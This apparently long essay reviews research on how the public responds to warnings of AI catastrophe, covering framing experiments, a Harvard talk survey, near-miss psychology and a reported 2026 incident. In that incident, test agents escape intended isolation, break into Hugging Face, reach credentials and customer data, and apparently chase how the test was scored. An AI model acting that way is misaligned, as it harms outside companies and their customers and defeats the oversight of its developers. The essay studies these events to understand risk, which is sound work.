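The theme of weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction, although such weapons can also kill millions. This is some evidence against the idea that people cannot respond to catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security helped the theme. It may also have done better because people already know what a weapon does, whereas an AI takeover needs explaining.

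They explain the poor result for extinction partly by terror management theory and partly by people's difficulty in relating to events outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. They also work in advocacy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in AI policy, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but the result does support the campaign strategy they recommend.

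### When people hear the whole argument

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard much more of the argument than a headline or slogan contains. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and the two took questions from the audience.

The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates how much opinions changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer. About 180 people had attended, so the comparison leaves out about half the audience.

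Kestin and Soares wrote up *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* themselves, and they list several further limits. The audience was unusual from the start, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question without that assumption.

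The less people had heard about the subject, the more likely they were to change their answers. Among those who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts may have had more responses to Soares's arguments, but two people are too few to support that explanation.

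Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied people who had not chosen to attend a talk. They mainly tested whether describing AI as "thinking" and "deciding" changes readers' views of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The excerpts included the claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

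After reading it, people thought AI was worse for society. The evidence for this was very strong, since their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. People also had less faith in safety testing, but the evidence for that change was weaker, with a ratio of about 37. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction, was inconclusive.

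Part of the change in answers about safety testing could come from the wording, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got the same set first. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because they asked the same question both times. Both results show only what people thought a few minutes after reading.

### Giving the victims a face

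Speakers can also try to make the danger vivid. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and half gave statistics.

Every story raised concern, but those with a single, named victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale. People also rated those stories as more vivid, and vividness accounted for most of the difference in the researchers' analysis. This doesn't prove that vividness was the cause, because the stories may also differ in other ways that go along with vividness. The small effect is consistent with the failed replication of the Rokia study.

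The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one set in the future and not based on a real news report. This is some evidence that people can care about events that haven't happened. But the story was about one person and a familiar kind of weapon. A speaker could also describe one of the eight billion victims of extinction, but nobody in this study read about anything on that scale.

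The previous study measured concern but not action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on climate change that measured donations as well as feelings. Some participants read a letter from a person living in 2050, and others read one from a future child of their own. Both letters made people feel more empathy for those who will be alive then, which overcame some of the distance that Anders and Weber worried about. But neither letter had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, and the letter from the reader's own child did no better than the one from a stranger.

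The forecast *AI 2027* is an attempt to make an entire catastrophe vivid by telling the story of a fictional AI company month by month. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone, and in another, people keep control. Trippenbach and colleagues think such a story feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three, which few people would guess. They did not test this explanation on readers of *AI 2027*, and readers might also find the story unrealistic because they disagree with its assumptions.

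The two endings may also be a problem. The letters experiment found tentative evidence that showing people several contrasting futures in one message makes the good ones seem less achievable. Scenario writers include a good ending to show that people still have a choice, and this effect would undermine that purpose.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs instead?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should lead with harms people already care about. They expect this to work in four steps:

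1. Campaigners talk about jobs, children and mental health.
2. Voters begin to care more about AI, and politicians notice.
3. Politicians pass general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Governments use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks.

They point to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They also admit that the third step could fail, because a government might answer the public's anger about chatbots with parental controls and do nothing more.

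The main objection to this advice is that it changes which risk people discuss. Testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide doesn't show whether a system hides its abilities from its developers. Someone who joins a campaign because she fears for her job may leave when the government pays for her retraining. She may also trust the organisers less if she learns that they were worried about extinction all along.

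The arguments also differ in kind. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The guests disagreed about existential risk and jobs mainly over forecasts and causes. Their disagreements about relationships depended more on values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as real companionship. A parent could be sure that it doesn't and still have no opinion about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

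Some remedies for one risk could worsen others. Richards and colleagues note that limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a system that nobody can control. But the same limits could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and easier for a few companies to dominate the market.

Campaigners might be able to discuss both extinction and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not lower concern about present harms. However, no group in their experiments read about both, and milder harms might make a serious one seem less serious, as they did in the drug advertisements. Campaigners who lead with present harms would also want to know whether these distract people from extinction, the reverse of what Hoes and Gilardi set out to test.

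The best message probably depends on what the campaigner wants. A campaign for independent testing of all powerful AI systems can reasonably begin with chatbots' effects on children, because testing would help with both that problem and catastrophic risk. But someone who wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence will eventually have to explain why it might kill everyone, because even strong concern about jobs doesn't imply that.

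### Nobody varied the number of warnings

None of these experiments varied how often people received a warning about AI catastrophe, so they don't test whether repeating such warnings causes complacency. Hoes and Gilardi showed five headlines to every group that read any. People in the best–worst test saw each message about three times on average, but they were choosing between messages, so their answers can't show whether all of the messages were becoming less effective.

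The Harvard survey comes closest to testing the effect of repetition, because it asked people how much they had already heard about the subject. Before the talk, those who had heard a great deal gave about the same estimates of the danger as those who had heard little. This is slight evidence against the idea that repetition makes people think the danger is smaller. But people tired of the subject probably did not attend the talk, and the survey did not ask how frightened people were.

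A proper test would not be very difficult. Researchers could send each participant twelve short articles over three months. One group would get one article about extinction by AI, another would get four, and the last would get twelve. The remaining articles would be about something unrelated. Everyone would then read the same new warning, estimate the risk, say how they felt, and decide whether to give some of their payment to an organization that works on AI safety.

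If the people who had read twelve warnings gave the same estimates as the others but felt less and donated less, they would be complacent in the strict sense. If their estimates were lower too, they might instead have stopped believing the warnings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 4,700 across all three groups. That is slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their last experiment. Researchers would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts and count the dropouts in each group, because the people most tired of the warnings might be the first to leave.

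## Whether smaller incidents make the worst outcome believable

People who are tired of warnings may still pay attention to an event. Some of those who worry about AI therefore hope that a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive, would make extinction seem like a real possibility. This is reasonable, since people tend to worry more about dangers they have experienced. But people who narrowly escape a disaster often become less careful afterwards.

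### Why an escape can reassure people

Most experiments on near misses use imaginary situations. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people about buying flood insurance and evacuating before a hurricane. In some participants' scenarios, they had escaped an earlier threat by luck. These participants chose less insurance than the others, in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate, even though they had information suggesting that the risk was high. According to Newswise, experts on risk and natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public.

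People also judge others' narrow escapes leniently. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA staff rated managers who had narrowly avoided failure about the same as managers who had succeeded. Dillon and Tinsley distinguished the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and proposed that a near miss lowers the felt risk. If so, a narrow escape could make a danger feel less real to people even when their estimate of the risk has not changed.

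Sometimes, though, people have good reason to lower their estimates after a near miss. Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023), in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, surveyed 241 people in and around Milan, where the river Seveso often floods after heavy rain. In autumn 2018 a severe storm flooded other parts of northern Italy, but the Seveso did not overflow. Everyone read about the river's history of flooding. Some also read about this near miss and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed, while the rest saw a map. Those who read about the near miss rated the risk of future floods at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for the others.

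Bogani and colleagues regard the lower rating as an underestimate. But these participants had learned something, because a river that gets through an exceptional storm without flooding may be less likely to flood in the next one. Reading about the escape also had no direct effect on whether people planned to protect their homes. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which people who thought floods less likely expected less damage, and those who expected less damage planned less protection.

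In 2019 Hurricane Dorian approached Florida as a Category 5 storm, the strongest kind, and then turned away. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 residents of threatened areas as the storm approached, and 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4 on the researchers' scale, but people's estimates of how likely a flood was and how much it would cost them had not changed reliably.

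So the feeling faded while the estimate stayed roughly the same, which is the gap the unreality claim describes. But most people worry less about floods when no hurricane is approaching. Without a survey from before Dorian formed, we can't tell whether the escape left respondents less worried than they were originally.

### Two ways to describe one escape

Some near misses do make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, attributed the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that did not occur conclude that the system is resilient and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened conclude that it is vulnerable and are more willing to take precautions.

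A writer can encourage either conclusion without changing the facts. Suppose a hurricane passes over a town and destroys no houses. If the local paper reports only this, readers will conclude that the town can withstand a hurricane. If it adds that a falling tree crushed an empty car, they can easily imagine somebody in the driver's seat.

In *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, Dillon explains that such details counteract the reassurance. She thinks they work by changing how bad the consequences seem rather than how likely the event seems. The results from Florida fit her explanation better than those from Milan, where people's estimates of likelihood fell.

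In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared three groups facing a hurricane threat. One group learned of an earlier near miss with no harmful consequences, another learned of a near miss with obvious harmful consequences, and a third learned of no earlier event. People who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. Hearing about it seems to have made them more optimistic, while their general willingness to take risks stayed the same.

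The experiment shows that mentioning damage can remove the false comfort of a near miss. But for a warning shot to help, a frightening near miss would have to leave people more careful than they would have been if nothing had happened. The most important comparison is therefore with the group that heard about no earlier event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way onto it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

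According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents had reached internal credentials, a database, some source code repositories and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped software with unauthorised changes, but Dubach points out that this doesn't mean the agents were unable to make any.

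The agents were still working on their test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, though METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Anthropic said its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests that its staff or partners had set up wrongly.

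In all these cases, people saw AI agents do things no one had permitted, but they did not see a lasting loss of control, in which agents keep hold of systems that people are trying to take back.

### Which step the incidents support

The incidents are much more relevant to some steps of the argument that AI could cause human extinction than to others. The table uses the four steps from AI Impacts' version of the argument.

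| Step | What the incidents add |
|---|---|
| People build AI systems that pursue goals | Little, because companies already sell such systems |
| People fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare | Some evidence, because the agents pursued a test result by means that nobody had allowed |
| The systems become capable enough to gain power | Some evidence, because they got past real companies' security, but not that they could keep what they had reached |
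| AI controls the future in ways that are bad for humans | No direct evidence |

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance should put the whole chain at 41%. If the incidents persuade her to raise the second step to 95%, the total rises to 49%. A sceptic who also gives the first three steps 80% each, but the last only 1%, starts at about 0.5%. Even if he became certain of the second step, his total would rise only to about 0.6%. He can understand the break-in in detail, agree that it was serious and still have good reason to think extinction very unlikely.

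His confidence may rest on the belief that people would notice the danger and step in, as Richards and colleagues argued with their "checkpoints". The break-in provides some evidence about whether they would. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind it had emerged in its research systems more than two months earlier, and called the incident a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) as much as of security. Before the agents got onto the internet, they had turned a piece of internal software into a message board. According to Axios, OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

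These early signs resemble the near misses described in Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen's *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, small failures that cause no immediate harm and people seldom remark on. Such signs are much easier to recognise in hindsight. Even so, OpenAI employs many people to look for this sort of behaviour, and they did not stop it in time.

### Evidence of danger or evidence of control?

The incidents also support a more reassuring view, that the companies found a fault during testing, when they ought to find it, and can now fix it. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it within days, and OpenAI soon admitted that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were running without some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI claims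 in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

The same events also give reason for concern. The attack was over by 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. OpenAI's claim about its products is also the company's own judgement of its safeguards. If those safeguards would have worked, OpenAI had left them out when testing some of its most capable systems.

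The choice between these views depends on why the damage stayed small. The Seveso's banks held the water in, so people in Milan had some reason to feel safer. But the agents got into Hugging Face, and the damage seems to have stayed small mostly because they were after something as minor as a test result, which is closer to luck than to a working safeguard. The later investigation better supports the reassuring view, because it shows that people can reconstruct what agents have done, at least when the agents do little to prevent it.

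A journalist could write either of these reports without getting a fact wrong:

- AI agents taking a test strayed into another company's systems. The company noticed, the developer helped to investigate, and nobody found any altered software that had reached customers.
- Hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test and reached another company's credentials and its customers' data. Their developer took a week to realise that they were its own. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more harm.

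Near-miss research suggests that readers of the first report would feel safer than readers of the second. It doesn't show what either group would think about extinction. The Floridians who escaped Dorian already knew that hurricanes flood houses, and that was the danger they had faced. The agents at Hugging Face did not come close to killing anyone. Readers would have to infer from a real but limited break-in that a much larger disaster of another kind could happen, and nobody in the hurricane experiments had to make that kind of inference.

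### The companies' response and the public's

OpenAI paused some of its work on new models after the break-in and delayed one called Astra, which it began releasing in September. Its technical report also sets out a plan to make its research systems more secure. These were costly decisions, but they don't show that extinction now feels more real to the people who made them. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop and check its systems, whatever it believes about extinction.

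The pauses are also not evidence that the public has mobilised. A few hundred executives and researchers can change a company's plans while most people have never heard of Hugging Face.

A poll could show whether opinions had changed by asking the same people the same questions before and after the news. It would have to ask about extinction separately from hacking, because a reader who learns that AI agents have stolen credentials may sensibly change her passwords without thinking about extinction any more than before. Pollsters would also need to ask again a few months later, since Italians' worry about nuclear war fell sharply within weeks of its peak.

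### When incidents keep ending well

If more incidents follow without causing great harm, people may come to expect that none ever will. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of Californians who received aftershock warnings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Those who had suffered little damage in the earthquake tended to assume that later shocks would do little damage too.

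Professionals can make this mistake too. Insulating foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

Like the decades without nuclear war, a short run of harmless incidents could rule out a very high risk per intrusion, but not a smaller one that should still worry people. People can also easily overlook how often the incidents happen. Suppose each intrusion has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. With two intrusions a year, the yearly chance of serious harm is about 2%. With twenty, it is about 18%. People would then see far more incidents end well and could easily feel safer, even though the yearly risk was about nine times as high. More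 capable agents might also do more damage per intrusion, which would make earlier incidents a poor guide.

Repeated incidents may cause habituation, but they could also keep people concerned by putting AI back in the news, and an incident that hurts somebody would be hard to see as proof that the system works. Companies could help people judge harmless incidents by reporting how many have occurred and what stopped each one. Readers could then take some comfort from an intrusion that a safeguard stopped, and less from one that ended harmlessly because the agents found what they were looking for.
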